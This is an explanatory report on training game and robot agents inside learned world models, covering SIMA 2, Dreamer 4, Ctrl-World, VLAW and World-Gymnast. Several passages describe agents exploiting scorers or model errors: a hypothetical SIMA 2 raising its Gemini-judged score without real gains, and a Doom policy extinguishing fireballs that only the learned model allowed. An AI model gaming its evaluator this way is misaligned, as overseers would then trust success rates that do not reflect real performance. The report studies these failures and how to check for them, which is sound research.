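ASKA and Minecraft are a better test of whether the agent can cope with somewhere new. SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than ten percentage points in each. The Minecraft test had 50 kinds of task, with 15 starting positions for each. SIMA 2 completed tasks of 26 kinds (52 per cent), while SIMA 1 completed only two kinds, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider. The 26 include kinds of task at which SIMA 2 often failed, so 52 per cent is not its success rate across all attempts.

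For comparison, the SIMA Team recruited people who played video games but had never tried Minecraft or ASKA. On their first attempts, they succeeded at about 19 per cent of a sample of 16 Minecraft tasks and 32 per cent of a sample of 25 ASKA tasks. People learned the games within two or three tasks, so these low figures describe only a player's first few minutes. People tended to fail because they ran out of time, while SIMA 2 failed because it explored badly.

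### The practice loop

SIMA 2's self-improvement uses three models, all based on Gemini. One sets the tasks, SIMA 2 attempts them, and one scores the attempts.

The task setter looks at the running game and writes an instruction that the agent can probably carry out from its current position, for example to open a nearby workshop's menu. SIMA 2 then attempts the task with keyboard and mouse. The scoring model rates the video of the attempt from 0 to 100, using a written rubric that covers whether the agent finished the task and whether it took unnecessary actions. A score of at least 50 counts as success.

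DeepMind stores the scored attempts and uses them to train the next version of SIMA 2. That version makes its own attempts, and the cycle repeats. The task setter can also use the scores to choose more tasks of the kinds that are difficult for the agent. People supply no new demonstrations during this process, although SIMA 2 starts with what it learned from earlier ones.

DeepMind first tried the loop in ASKA with a fixed list of tasks. It left out the task setter to see whether practice alone helped. At the start, SIMA 2 reached 50 points on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds, it reached 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people with several hours' experience of the game. It had learned to recognise a rain collector and to put out a campfire.

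With the task setter switched on, the agent practised skills that would help it progress through the game. It struggled at first with ASKA's crafting menu, which differs from those in the training games, so the task setter focused on that menu. A person then gave the improved agent instructions for working through the game's sequence of inventions. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

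The shelter is stronger evidence of progress than the scores on the fixed list. Those scores came from the same Gemini model that supplied the training signal, whereas ASKA's own rules determine whether a player has gathered the materials and built a shelter. The progress therefore can't be just the agent learning to get higher scores from Gemini.

### Candy stores and mushrooms

ASKA is one game with one set of rules, so an agent that practises there long enough may become good only at ASKA. A world model can generate a different environment for every prompt. The SIMA Team connects this to a 2019 proposal by Jeff Clune, one of its members. He argued that to keep learning indefinitely, an agent needs a source that can produce any type of environment, and that a neural network could be that source.

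Before practising in any generated worlds, SIMA 2 could already find its way to particular objects in a range of photorealistic Genie 3 scenes. These scenes differed considerably from the games and research simulators in which it had done all its training. DeepMind presented these runs as demonstrations and gave no success rate.

For the self-improvement experiment, DeepMind divided the generated worlds into urban ones for practice and natural ones for testing. The tasks were mostly navigation, such as finding a lollipop in a candy store in one urban world and reaching a red mushroom in one natural world. Practice raised SIMA 2's scores on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the natural tasks, although the agent had not practised in any natural world.

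The improvement in natural worlds matters most, because it shows that SIMA 2 had learned more than the layout of a few shops. But the gains are measured in rubric points, which don't translate directly into successes. A 25-point gain turns the typical attempt from a failure into a success if the score starts at 40, but not if it starts at 20. The SIMA Team also doesn't say how many attempts each score averages. If there were only a few, luck could explain some of the smaller changes.

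Both sets of worlds also came from Genie 3. Suppose that Genie 3 tends to place the object named in its prompt straight ahead of the camera. An agent could then improve by walking forward more readily, and that habit would help it in a forest as well as on a street. The habit would be useless in a real warehouse, where the object could be anywhere around the robot. One way to check for this would be to test the agent, after its practice in Genie 3, in a conventional game it had never seen. The SIMA Team reports no such test.

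### Keeping the goal out of the world model

DeepMind had tested an earlier version of SIMA in Genie 3 in August 2025, without training it there. The agent's goals in a generated warehouse included approaching a bright green trash compactor and walking to a packed red forklift. *DeepMind thinks its new Genie 3 world model presents a stepping stone* (2025) quotes Jack Parker-Holder as saying that it succeeded "in all three cases". Three successes are weak evidence of reliability, since an agent that succeeds 40 per cent of the time has about a 1 in 16 chance of succeeding three times in a row.

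The design of the test is more useful than its result, because Genie 3 received SIMA's movements but not its instructions. If x stands for the frames, a for the agent's actions, w for the description of the world and g for the goal, the arrangement means that

P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁ … xₜ, a₁ … aₜ, w, g) = P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁ … xₜ, a₁ … aₜ, w)

Given the earlier frames, the actions and the description, the next frame does not depend on the goal. Suppose SIMA starts twice from the same picture of the warehouse, once with the instruction to reach the forklift and once to reach the compactor. If it reliably ends up at the object it was told to find, its actions must be responsible, because the instruction could affect the scene only through them. The Apollo demonstration, with its text captions, did not have this separation.

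Parker-Holder and Fruchter describe giving SIMA several distinct goals in each world, which is close to this test. A full version would repeat every goal many times and include an agent that ignores its instructions and wanders. If this agent reached the forklift in 30 per cent of runs and SIMA reached it in 80 per cent, the difference would be a fair measure of how well SIMA follows instructions in that warehouse.

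The description of the world can still give Genie 3 some information about the goal. For example, a tester might ask for a forest with a red mushroom beside the path and then send the agent to find a red mushroom. It would be safer to generate a forest from a general description, look at what it contains, and only then choose the target.

The separation also does not establish whether the world responds correctly to an action. If Genie 3 let SIMA walk through a shelf, SIMA might reach the forklift entirely by its own choices, but along a route that no robot could follow.

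### When the scoring model is wrong

In Genie 3, the scoring model scores attempts from the video alone. The SIMA Team adjusted the wording of the rubric until the scores agreed with people's judgments of which of two videos was better, using a small set of attempts. This agreement is reasonable evidence that the model can rank attempts, but weaker evidence that 50 points is the right threshold for success.

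During training, the agent can learn to exploit any mistakes the scoring model still makes. As an invented example, suppose SIMA 2 really reaches its target in 40 per cent of attempts, and the scoring model passes 90 per cent of the real successes and 20 per cent of the failures. The measured success rate is then 48 per cent. If the agent gets no better at reaching mushrooms but learns to stop where the mushroom looks close on the screen, the scoring model might start to pass half of the failures. The measured rate would then rise by 18 points to 66 per cent, while the real rate stayed at 40 per cent.

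Testing in natural worlds would not reveal this problem if the same model scored those attempts too. The three Gemini models also do little to catch one another's errors. If Gemini tends to mistake a certain red flower for a mushroom, SIMA 2 may walk to the flower and the scoring model may count this as reaching the mushroom.

DeepMind could find out fairly cheaply by having people judge a sample of attempts from before and after practice, without telling them which were which. It already pays five people to judge each video in some of its game tests. The shelter in ASKA makes it unlikely that the loop teaches the agent only to raise its score from the scoring model, but DeepMind has not published a similar independent check for the Genie 3 results.

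### What a robot could use

Google DeepMind says that navigation, tool use and working with others on a task are building blocks for future robots. The technical report suggests that a SIMA-like agent might one day control a real robot through a keyboard and mouse, but it includes no experiments with real robots.

This is plausible for navigation. Many wheeled robots already accept commands such as "forward" and "turn left", and their own software controls the motors. SIMA 2's ability to understand "the packed red forklift", look around for it and head towards it could be useful on such a robot. The SIMA Team also tried having Gemini Pro direct SIMA 2 by reviewing recent video at intervals and issuing the next instruction. Together, the two models followed a diagram to build a campfire in a game. A robot could use a similar arrangement, with another layer below SIMA 2 to control its arms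 and wheels.

Most of the difficulty of handling objects lies in that lower layer, and SIMA 2 can't practise it by pressing keys in ASKA or Genie 3. In many games, a player gathers berries by standing near a bush and pressing a key, and the game moves the berries into the player's bag. A robot has to position its fingers around each berry and squeeze hard enough to hold it without crushing it.

Even SIMA 2's navigation might not transfer completely to a robot. Walking into a wall in a game usually delays the agent by only a second or two, so it may learn to brush past obstacles that a real robot should keep well away from.

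The SIMA Team reports that SIMA 2 struggles with precise keyboard and mouse control, reliable visual understanding of complicated scenes, and long tasks that require many steps of reasoning and checking. It also has a short memory, because a longer one would slow its responses. A short memory would soon hinder a robot searching a warehouse, which has to remember which aisles it has visited.

Julian Togelius, an associate professor at New York University, called SIMA 2 an interesting result and said earlier attempts to train one system on many games had not succeeded. He was open-minded about its use in robotics but said "the real world is both harder and easier than video games", according to *NYU's Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*.

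### From Genie 3 to Genie 4

Google DeepMind does not appear to have released a successor to SIMA 2. In early November 2026, the SIMA entry on its home page still linked to the 2025 announcement of SIMA 2. As of early December, no one has published a result for an agent trained in Genie 4.

Since November 2026, outside researchers have been able to run part of the experiment. Most researchers would need a different agent, because DeepMind offered SIMA 2 only to a small group of academics and game developers. To compare an agent before and after practice, they might give each version 25 one-minute attempts at each of 20 navigation tasks. Those 1,000 attempts would cost about $6,000 at Genie 4's public price, and should be enough to detect an average improvement of ten percentage points. The practice would cost extra, probably much more than the test.

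Researchers would also have to keep the agent's goal out of Genie 4's input, which takes more care than it did with Genie 3. If a researcher typed "the agent finds the red mushroom" as a live prompt, the Gemini models that steer Genie 4 might make one appear in front of the agent. The instruction should go only to the agent, while Genie 4 receives the opening description and the key presses.

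## Dreamer 4: an agent that learned Minecraft inside a learned model

Dreamer 4 is a Google DeepMind agent that learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft by practising in a learned model of the game. DeepMind tested it in Minecraft itself, whereas SIMA 2 practised in Genie 3 and was tested there too. Dreamer 4's tests therefore show whether practice in a learned model improves behaviour outside it. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) found in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* that it does, although the agent reached a diamond in fewer than one attempt in a hundred.

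To get a diamond, a player has to cut wood, make a wooden pickaxe, dig stone for a better one, mine and smelt iron, and make an iron pickaxe that can break diamond ore. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. An earlier version of Dreamer found diamonds within 100 million steps of play in the real game, according to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). Dreamer 4 learned only from recordings, a restriction Hafner and colleagues imposed because a half-trained robot often can't safely learn by trial and error in the physical world.

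### Three stages of training

Paid players made the recordings, which total 2,541 hours of Minecraft, for an earlier OpenAI project called VPT. The recordings include video at 20 frames per second, every key press and mouse movement, and a log of events such as crafting a pickaxe.

In the first stage, Dreamer 4 learns the world model. One network compresses each frame into a short code, and another predicts the next frame's code from the earlier codes and the player's actions. The second network learns by repairing damaged codes. The training program mixes the code of a real frame, z₁, with random noise, z₀:

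z_τ = (1 − τ)z₀ + τz₁

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the clean code. The network receives the mixture and predicts z₁. To generate a new frame, the network starts from noise and cleans it up in steps. A standard design with 64 steps generated only 0.8 frames per second on one Nvidia H100 chip. Dreamer 4 needs only four steps, because its network also learns to make one large step end where two half-sized steps would. With other speedups, it generates 21 frames per second on one H100, slightly faster than Minecraft runs.

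In the second stage, Hafner and colleagues add a policy and a reward predictor to the network. Both receive a code for one of 20 tasks, such as mining a log or crafting a furnace. The policy learns to imitate people completing that task, and the reward predictor learns from the event log to recognise success.

The part of the network that predicts frames can't access the task code, so the goal can affect the generated game only through the agent's actions, as in SIMA's tests in Genie 3. Half of the clips in this stage show a player completing a task. Hafner and colleagues train the frame predictor only on the other half, a uniform sample of play, because including the first half would overrepresent successful attempts.

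The third stage is reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by rewards, on rollouts generated by the world model, which stays fixed. Each rollout starts from a moment in the recordings. The policy chooses an action, the world model generates the next code, the reward predictor scores it, and the cycle repeats. Another output, the value estimate, predicts the rewards still to come, so a rollout does not have to continue until the agent gets a diamond. Training makes actions more likely when the results are better than the value estimate predicted, and less likely when they are worse.

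Each frame of delay reduces a reward's weight by 0.3 per cent, so a reward 17 seconds away counts about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. Training also penalises the policy for differing from a frozen copy of the imitation policy.

### From logs to diamonds

Hafner and colleagues tested each agent in 1,000 hour-long episodes of the real game, each starting in a new random world with an empty inventory. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which the agent obtained each item. It includes the finished Dreamer 4 and three agents trained only by imitation. The first starts from Dreamer 4's world model and is Dreamer 4 before the third stage. The second starts from Gemma 3, a Google model trained on text and images, and the third starts from an untrained network.

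| Item | Dreamer 4 | Imitation, world model | Imitation, Gemma 3 | Imitation, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 99.1 | 99.6 | 98.5 | 97.3 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 96.6 | 97.3 | 94.1 | 86.5 |
| Stone pickaxe | 90.1 | 89.4 | 76.7 | 53.8 |
| Iron ore | 66.7 | 62.9 | 46.3 | 26.5 |
| Iron ingot | 39.5 | 27.8 | 22.5 | 4.3 |
| Iron pickaxe | 29.0 | 16.9 | 11.2 | 0.6 |
| Diamond | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

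Practice on generated rollouts raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 16.9 to 29.0 per cent and cut the average time to make one from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. It made almost no difference to the early items, which the imitation agent already obtained nearly every time. Learning to predict video accounted for more of the gain over the untrained network, raising the iron pickaxe rate by 16 points before practice began.

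Dreamer 4 mined a diamond in seven of 1,000 episodes, while the imitation agent never did. If the two agents were equally good, the chance that all seven successes would go to Dreamer 4 is about 1 in 128, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But a success rate of 0.7 per cent is far from mastery. During the tests, the agent also followed a fixed list of 25 instructions, from mining ten logs to mining a diamond, rather than working out the steps itself.

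OpenAI's best imitation agent from the VPT project, trained on 270,000 hours of web video, never made even a wooden pickaxe. Dreamer 4 had a slight advantage in this comparison because, unlike the VPT agent, it received a list of tasks. An imitation agent that Hafner and colleagues trained without the list still made a wooden pickaxe in 34 per cent of episodes.

### How much the model learned from unlabelled video

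Recording every key press is harder than collecting video, so Hafner and colleagues tested how much of the video the world model needed actions for. They trained versions of the model on all 2,541 hours of video but included the players' actions for only part of it. They then compared 16-frame generated clips with the real footage and scored each version on a scale where 0 per cent means no better than a model trained without actions and 100 per cent means as good as one trained with all of them.

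With action labels for ten hours of video, the model reached 53 per cent on a measure of pixel accuracy and 75 per cent on a measure of image structure. With labels for 100 hours, about 4 per cent of the recordings, it reached 85 and 100 per cent. This is good evidence that a world model can learn most of what it needs from video without action labels. But the test covered predictions of less than a second, and the agent that found diamonds learned from all the labels. The experiment didn't test how well an agent would do after practising in the 100-hour version.

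People also tried to complete 16 tasks inside Dreamer 4's learned model, such as building a wall or riding a boat. They succeeded at 14, compared with five in Oasis, an earlier learned model of Minecraft. After a player placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to add large structures the player hadn't built, so an agent practising there could learn that placing a few blocks is enough to make a house.

Dreamer 4's world model uses only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and it sometimes blurs items in the inventory or turns them into something else.

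### Fireballs that go out

A policy in training can learn to exploit faults like these. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) describe a well-known example of this model exploitation in *World Models*. They built a learned copy of a scenario from the shooting game Doom, in which monsters throw fireballs across a room and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

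The world model learned from 10,000 games played with random actions. It predicted a compressed version of the next frame and whether the player would die. A policy with only 1,088 parameters then trained entirely inside the model. In early experiments, the policy found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing at all in some rollouts. It could also move in ways that extinguished a fireball as it began to form, which no movement can do in the real game.

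Ha and Schmidhuber gave two explanations. The policy visited situations unlike those in the training games, and the model predicted these situations poorly. The policy could also read the model's internal memory, which made it easier to find movements that pushed the memory into a favourable state. Dreamer 4's policy also reads its world model's internal state, but an outside agent practising in Genie 4 would receive only video and sound.

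To fix this, they made the learned game less predictable. The model produces several possible continuations with a probability for each, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks the less likely ones. They trained one policy at each of five temperatures and tested all five policies in the real game.

| Temperature | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the real game |
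|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the model always stood idle, so nearly any policy survived. The resulting policy scored 193 in the real game, below the 210 scored by moving at random. At 1.15, fireballs flew less predictably than in the real game, and a trick that depended on one exact response from the model no longer worked reliably, so the policy had to learn to dodge.

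Choosing the temperature still requires real trials. Scores in the learned game fall steadily as the temperature rises, so Ha and Schmidhuber could identify 1.15 as the best choice only by running the policies in the real game. Random variation also does little about an error that the model makes every time.

### Staying close to the recordings

For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed working in rounds. The policy acts in the real environment, the world model is corrected using the new recordings, and the policy trains again. If the policy has learned to put out fireballs in the world model, the next recordings will show it being hit. The earlier Dreamer agents learned this way, but the method requires access to the real environment during training.

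Other methods limit how far a policy can go into situations where the model is unreliable. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes methods that use generated rollouts of fewer than ten steps, so that errors have little time to build up. MOReL estimates where the model is uncertain and ends the rollout there by putting the policy in a state it can't leave. The policy then learns to avoid those situations, including some that would have been safe.

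Dreamer 4's main protection against exploiting errors in the world model is the penalty for departing from imitation. Suppose people almost never hit a furnace with a fish, and the world model wrongly produces an iron ingot when someone does. Without the penalty, a policy might discover this and do it constantly. With it, the gain in reward has to outweigh the penalty for behaving so unlike the people in the recordings. Starting each rollout from a recorded moment also keeps practice near situations the world model was trained on. The improvement in the real game is evidence that exploitation did not dominate Dreamer 4's training. However, staying close to recorded play makes the policy less likely to discover a good strategy that no player used.

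### How errors add up

Small mistakes accumulate even when the policy doesn't seek them out. *Total variation* measures the mistake at one step, as the largest difference between any event's probability in the model and its probability in reality. If a monster has a 30 per cent chance of firing in the real game and a 29 per cent chance in the learned one, and nothing else differs, the total variation is 0.01.

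Suppose that it is at most e at every step, whatever has happened so far, and that the same policy runs in reality and in the model from the same start. It is possible to pair the random draws so that two runs that have matched so far separate at the next step with a probability of at most e. The chance that they still match after H steps is then at least (1 − e)ᴴ. Matching runs either both succeed or both fail, so the two success probabilities obey

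|p_real − p_model| ≤ 1 − (1 − e)ᴴ ≤ He

Genie 4 runs at 24 frames per second, so two minutes of generated video take 2,880 steps (H = 2,880). To guarantee that a policy's success rate in the generated world is within 10 percentage points of its real one, H × e must be at most 0.1, so e must be below about 0.000035. The two runs could then separate only about once in 28,800 frames, or 20 minutes of video. If e were 0.001, the success rates could differ by as much as 94 points.

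No current video generator is likely to meet this standard, because total variation counts every visible difference. If a detector can tell a generated next frame from a real one 75 per cent of the time, e is at least 0.5. If e were 0.000035, even the best possible detector would be right only 50.002 per cent of the time.

This worst case assumes that every separation changes the outcome between success and failure, always in the same direction. In practice, most visible differences don't affect the task. A generated leaf can move differently without changing whether the agent cuts down the tree. Some errors help the policy and others hurt it, so they partly cancel. A policy that observes the result of each action can also recover from a small error, for example by swinging again when a block fails to break.

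The bound also treats the model as equally bad everywhere. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version that averages the error over the situations a policy encounters in the model. For example, if an agent never enters a lava cave, its performance doesn't suffer when the model draws lava badly.

In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) compared a related bound on the error in total reward with the actual error in 525 small control problems. The bound always held, and in the median case it was about 65 times the actual error. In a few cases, the actual error came within 0.1 per cent of the bound. The problems were simple and had no randomness, so the factor of 65 does not carry over to video.

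The average is also less reassuring during training, because training changes which situations the policy encounters. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if some policy A scores higher than a policy B in the model but lower in reality. The paper proves that when policies can vary continuously, every imperfect model is exploitable unless all policies rank exactly as they do in reality or all score the same in the model. The proof covers environments with a finite number of states and actions.

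Many of these reversals are too small to matter, so the paper also asks when large ones are impossible. Let h be the effective horizon, the number of steps over which future rewards still carry substantial weight, and let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1. Rearranged, the result rules out reversals in which both the model and reality favour their preferred policy by more than ε if the error per step is at most

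ε / ((h − 1)(h − ε))

Dreamer 4's discount factor of 0.997 gives a horizon of 1/(1 − 0.997), or about 333 frames (17 seconds). To rule out reversals larger than a tenth of the maximum total reward, the error per step would have to be below about 0.0003. This limit is ten times the one for two minutes of video, mainly because the horizon is shorter, but it is still far lower than any video generator is likely to achieve.

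Timor and colleagues show that random errors in the reward predictor average out over many rollouts, but systematic errors do not. For example, if the predictor regularly gives credit for standing next to diamond ore, more practice will teach the agent to stand there.

### Memory and drift in 2026

Since Dreamer 4, researchers have tried to keep predictions accurate for longer. *Embodied Graph* (2026) introduces a model that represents relations between things in the scene. In Minecraft, it was the only method in its comparison to find diamonds within 5 million training steps. Its prediction error also stayed nearly level over long generated rollouts, unlike Dreamer 3's. The comparison is based on three training runs per method.

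A longer memory may not help a model if the memory contains errors. *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) tested models on sessions in which an agent wanders through a grid of rooms and returns to some of them. On each return, the model had to predict the room from its record of the session. One method of fitting a longer history into the same amount of computer memory helped when the record contained true frames, but not when it contained the model's own earlier predictions, which make up almost all of the record in a generated world.

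*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) reports that a group of agents finished the real game by writing programs to play it. Dreamer 4 no longer has an impressive score, but it is still relevant to Genie 4 because it practised inside a learned model.

### From one game to any prompt

Dreamer 4 practised in a model of the game it would later play. Genie 4 is a general model, and a developer who prompts it for a kitchen gets an invented one. The error e is undefined until the developer specifies a real kitchen to compare the invented one with.

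Even a perfect general model could be misleading about a particular place. Suppose a type of drawer slides open easily in 80 per cent of kitchens and sticks in the rest. In a model that reproduces these proportions, a gentle pull will work 80 per cent of the time, but in a real kitchen where the drawer sticks, a gentle pull will always fail. Practising on many versions could still help if the policy learns to pull harder when the drawer doesn't move. This is the reasoning behind domain randomization, and a general model can supply far more variety than a copy of one game.

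Training on varied video may also help a model apply familiar controls in new places. Hafner and colleagues trained one version of their model with action labels only for Minecraft's ordinary landscape, plus unlabelled video of the Nether and the End, two regions with different scenery and materials. It still gained 76 to 80 per cent of the benefit of having labels for everything. But a version trained without any video of the Nether predicted it poorly. Genie 4's wide range of training video could likewise help a robot developer, although a robot's joint commands differ much more from keyboard controls than the Nether does from a Minecraft forest.

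Dreamer 4's safeguards are harder to transfer. They depend on recordings of people doing the right tasks in the right environment, with a log that marks each success. If a developer uses a generated kitchen because nobody has recorded the robot in that setting, the agent has no recorded behaviour to stay close to. A text prompt doesn't provide a log of successes either.

In 2025, Hafner and colleagues thought general models such as Genie 3 simulated objects too imprecisely to train successful agents. They could not include Genie 3 in their Minecraft tests because it accepted only camera movements and one all-purpose "interact" button. DeepMind has published no comparable test of Genie 4.

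A compromise is to train a model on varied video and then adapt it to recordings from the machine that will use it. Hafner and colleagues suggest pretraining on internet video and adding small amounts of corrective data from the real environment. They also trained their world model on 180 hours of robot-arm recordings, including failed attempts. People could then steer the generated arm to lift objects and turn over a bowl. They did not train a policy for the arm, but the Ctrl-World project did so with a real robot.

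## Ctrl-World: improving a robot arm's policy with generated trials

Ctrl-World is a world model of a robot arm. Researchers at Stanford and Tsinghua universities had an existing policy attempt new tasks inside it, kept the attempts that succeeded, and trained the policy to imitate them. *Ctrl-World* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the policy's success rate on a real arm then rose from 38.7 to 83.4 per cent on these tasks, which involved unfamiliar instructions or objects.

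The policy was π0.5, made by the company Physical Intelligence. It is a *vision-language-action* policy, which means it takes camera images and a written instruction and returns commands for the arm.

### Three camera views and fifteen commands

The robot is a Panda arm with a gripper. Two cameras stand beside the table and a third is mounted on the arm's wrist. Ctrl-World generates all three views together, each 192 by 320 pixels. The wrist view shows whether the fingers have reached around an object, which the side views often don't show. In earlier models that generated only a side view, an object sometimes jumped into the gripper before the fingers touched it.

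The policy sends 15 commands for each second of movement. These specify how fast each joint should turn, but Ctrl-World takes the gripper's position and orientation as input. A small network therefore estimates the joint angles the commands will produce, which, together with the arm's known geometry, determine the gripper's position and orientation. Ctrl-World keeps five of the 15 positions and generates one frame for each. Commands that differ by only a few centimetres produce visibly different videos.

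The model also receives seven earlier frames, spaced one to two seconds apart and labelled with the arm's pose in each. When the wrist camera returns to a spot it has already filmed, the model can look up the frame with the matching pose. In one example, the prediction for the fourth second drew heavily on the opening frame, when the arm had been in a similar pose.

Guo and colleagues removed these features in turn and measured the pixel accuracy of the wrist view. Without a separate command for each frame, accuracy fell from 19.2 to 15.7 decibels, meaning the squared error more than doubled. Generating the views separately lowered it almost as much, while removing the memory lowered it by only 0.3 decibels.

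Ctrl-World began as Stable Video Diffusion, an ordinary video generator with 1.5 billion parameters. The team added a small network for the arm's movements and trained the model for two to three days on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The training data was DROID, a public collection of 95,599 recorded trials with this type of robot in 564 scenes. About 76,000 of the trials succeeded and 19,000 failed.

### A glove and a box

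One of the new tasks was to put a glove in a box, which π0.5 completed in only 20 per cent of real trials. A practice run starts from a real image of the table. The policy uses the image to produce about a second of commands, and Ctrl-World generates the next second of video. The policy then receives the last generated images and produces its next commands.

From the same starting image, π0.5 tends to do the same thing every time, such as reaching for the same wrong object. To get more variety, the team moved the arm to random starting positions or had a language model rephrase the instruction. For example, "Place glove in box" became "pick up the cloth and put it inside the box".

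The team generated 400 trials for each task. People watched them and kept 25 to 50 successful ones. The team then trained π0.5 for 2,000 steps to reproduce the commands in those trials, and collected no new real trials for this training. They then tested the policy on the real arm.

| Type of task | Number of tasks | Real success before | Real success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking an object by its position | 8 | 28.8% | 87.5% |
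| Picking an object by its size | 4 | 43.8% | 91.3% |
| Folding a towel in a given direction | 4 | 57.5% | 80.0% |
| Handling an unfamiliar object | 2 | 25.0% | 75.0% |

The overall figures of 38.7 and 83.4 per cent are averages of the four rows. The success rates for single tasks are all multiples of 5 per cent, which suggests 20 trials per task. All 18 tasks improved, so the result is very unlikely to be luck.

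Before this training, the policy could already pick up a cloth, but it didn't connect the word "glove" with the object on the table. Training on the selected trials probably taught it to connect the new wording with movements it could already make, which is a narrower improvement than the figures suggest. Guo and colleagues expect that Ctrl-World is not accurate enough to improve the policy's handling of objects when the instructions are already familiar. They also didn't compare the policy with one that had practised on the real arm for a similar time, so the experiment doesn't show how much real practice the generated video saved.

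### How well generated trials matched real ones

To check the model, the team ran three policies on seven tasks, on the real arm and in Ctrl-World, from the same starting images. Averaged over the 21 combinations, the policies succeeded in 53 per cent of real trials and 32 per cent of generated ones. The success rate was lower in the generated trials for every combination. At picking up an object and putting it in a container, π0.5 succeeded in 85 per cent of real trials and 70 per cent of generated ones, but at closing a laptop the rates were 70 and 5 per cent.

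Ctrl-World matched reality more closely on how often the arm attempted the right task, whether or not it succeeded. The averages were 57 per cent in reality and 45 per cent in Ctrl-World.

Guo and colleagues attribute the gap to errors in collisions, sliding and rotation. In real trials, the policy also often tries again after a failed grasp, but the generated trials did not always reproduce this. The model can fail at precise or long tasks, and its performance depends on the starting image.

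For this kind of training, underestimating success is less harmful than overestimating it. Discarding a good attempt that looks like a failure wastes some computing time, but the policy learns to copy a failed attempt that looks like a success.

### VLAW: adding real failures

The same laboratories tried harder tasks in February 2026. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) had the arm stack blocks, wipe a whiteboard, open a book, scoop snacks into a bowl and draw a circle. The hard part of these tasks is the physical handling rather than understanding the instruction.

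The team first trained π0.5 on 25 demonstrations of each type of task. The policy then made 50 real attempts at each type, and the team recorded which succeeded. They trained Ctrl-World further on all of these attempts, including the failures, together with the DROID recordings. The updated model generated 500 trials for each type of task. The team then trained the policy on the successful real and generated trials, and repeated the cycle once.

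The team replaced the human judges of generated trials with Qwen3-VL, a model that accepts video and text, and trained it on the results of the real attempts. When prompted for a yes or no, it still labelled eight of the 18 failed trials in a hand-checked sample as successes. The team therefore counted a trial as successful only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 80 per cent, which reduced the number of false successes.

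For comparison, another copy of the policy trained only on successful real trials, with the same number of real attempts. The table shows success rates over 50 real trials of each type of task.

| Task | Before | Real trials only | Real and generated trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 62% | 88% | 92% |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 46% | 76% | 86% |
| Opening a book | 56% | 82% | 86% |
| Scooping snacks | 44% | 74% | 92% |
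| Drawing a circle | 22% | 56% | 78% |
| Average | 46.0% | 75.2% | 86.8% |

Most of the improvement came from the real trials, which added 29.2 points. The generated trials added another 11.6 points, with a standard error of about 3.5, so that gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

The generated trials helped most with drawing a circle, where they added 22 points. At a success rate of 22 per cent, 50 real attempts provide only about 11 successes to imitate. A world model can supply more, provided that the same commands would also work on the real arm.

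### World-Gymnast: a world model against a physics engine

Developers can already give robots simulated practice in physics engines, so it matters whether a world model works better. *World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares the two using a small arm called the WidowX. The researchers started with OpenVLA-OFT, another vision-language-action policy, and tested each trained version on the real arm 50 times per task.

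One version practised in a world model, with OpenAI's GPT-4o judging from the video whether each attempt succeeded. This policy learned by trial and error instead of only imitating successes. It made eight attempts from the same starting image, and each received a score of

A = (r − μ)/σ

where r is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of r over the eight attempts. If two of the eight succeed, each success scores about 1.6 and each failure about −0.5. Training makes the commands from the successful attempts more likely and those from the failed attempts less likely. A group in which every attempt has the same result teaches nothing, so the team leaves it out.

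Another version was trained in SIMPLER, a simulator that runs on a physics engine. A third was trained to imitate generated trials that a model had judged successful, much as in Ctrl-World.

| Task | Before | Imitating generated successes | Practice in SIMPLER | Practice in the world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 30% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 60% | 74% | 62% |
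| Put the eggplant in the sink | 4% | 10% | 32% | 72% |
| Put the eggplant in the basket | 8% | 17% | 40% | 78% |

Practice in the world model gave the best result on three of the four tasks, although the model had not been trained on these tasks. SIMPLER should have had an advantage because it had digital copies of the test scenes. But the policy succeeded so rarely in SIMPLER that Sharma and colleagues had to reward partial progress, and a better reward might have raised SIMPLER's results. The experiment is good evidence that a world model can beat a physics engine, but with only one policy and four tasks, it is not good evidence that a world model usually will.

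Imitating generated successes hardly helped here. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the policy copied false successes, which occur when the world model generates the wrong outcome or the judge misclassifies the video. Imitation may have worked much better in the original Ctrl-World experiment because people chose the trials and the policy mainly had to learn which object to pick.

Learning by trial and error is also vulnerable to model exploitation, so Sharma and colleagues recommend rigorous safety checks before anyone uses a policy trained this way where mistakes are dangerous.

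### Packing a phone in four stages

Errors have more time to accumulate in longer tasks. In *WoVR+*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot to pack a phone in a box, a task that takes about 70 seconds. The robot positions the base of the box, puts the phone in, turns the lid over and passes it between its hands, and closes the box.

When the team's world model generated the whole task, objects drifted or disappeared, and the later stages appeared to succeed more often than they really did. The team therefore started practice runs at the beginning of each stage, using real recorded images. The policy practised all four stages equally often and received a reward for completing each one.

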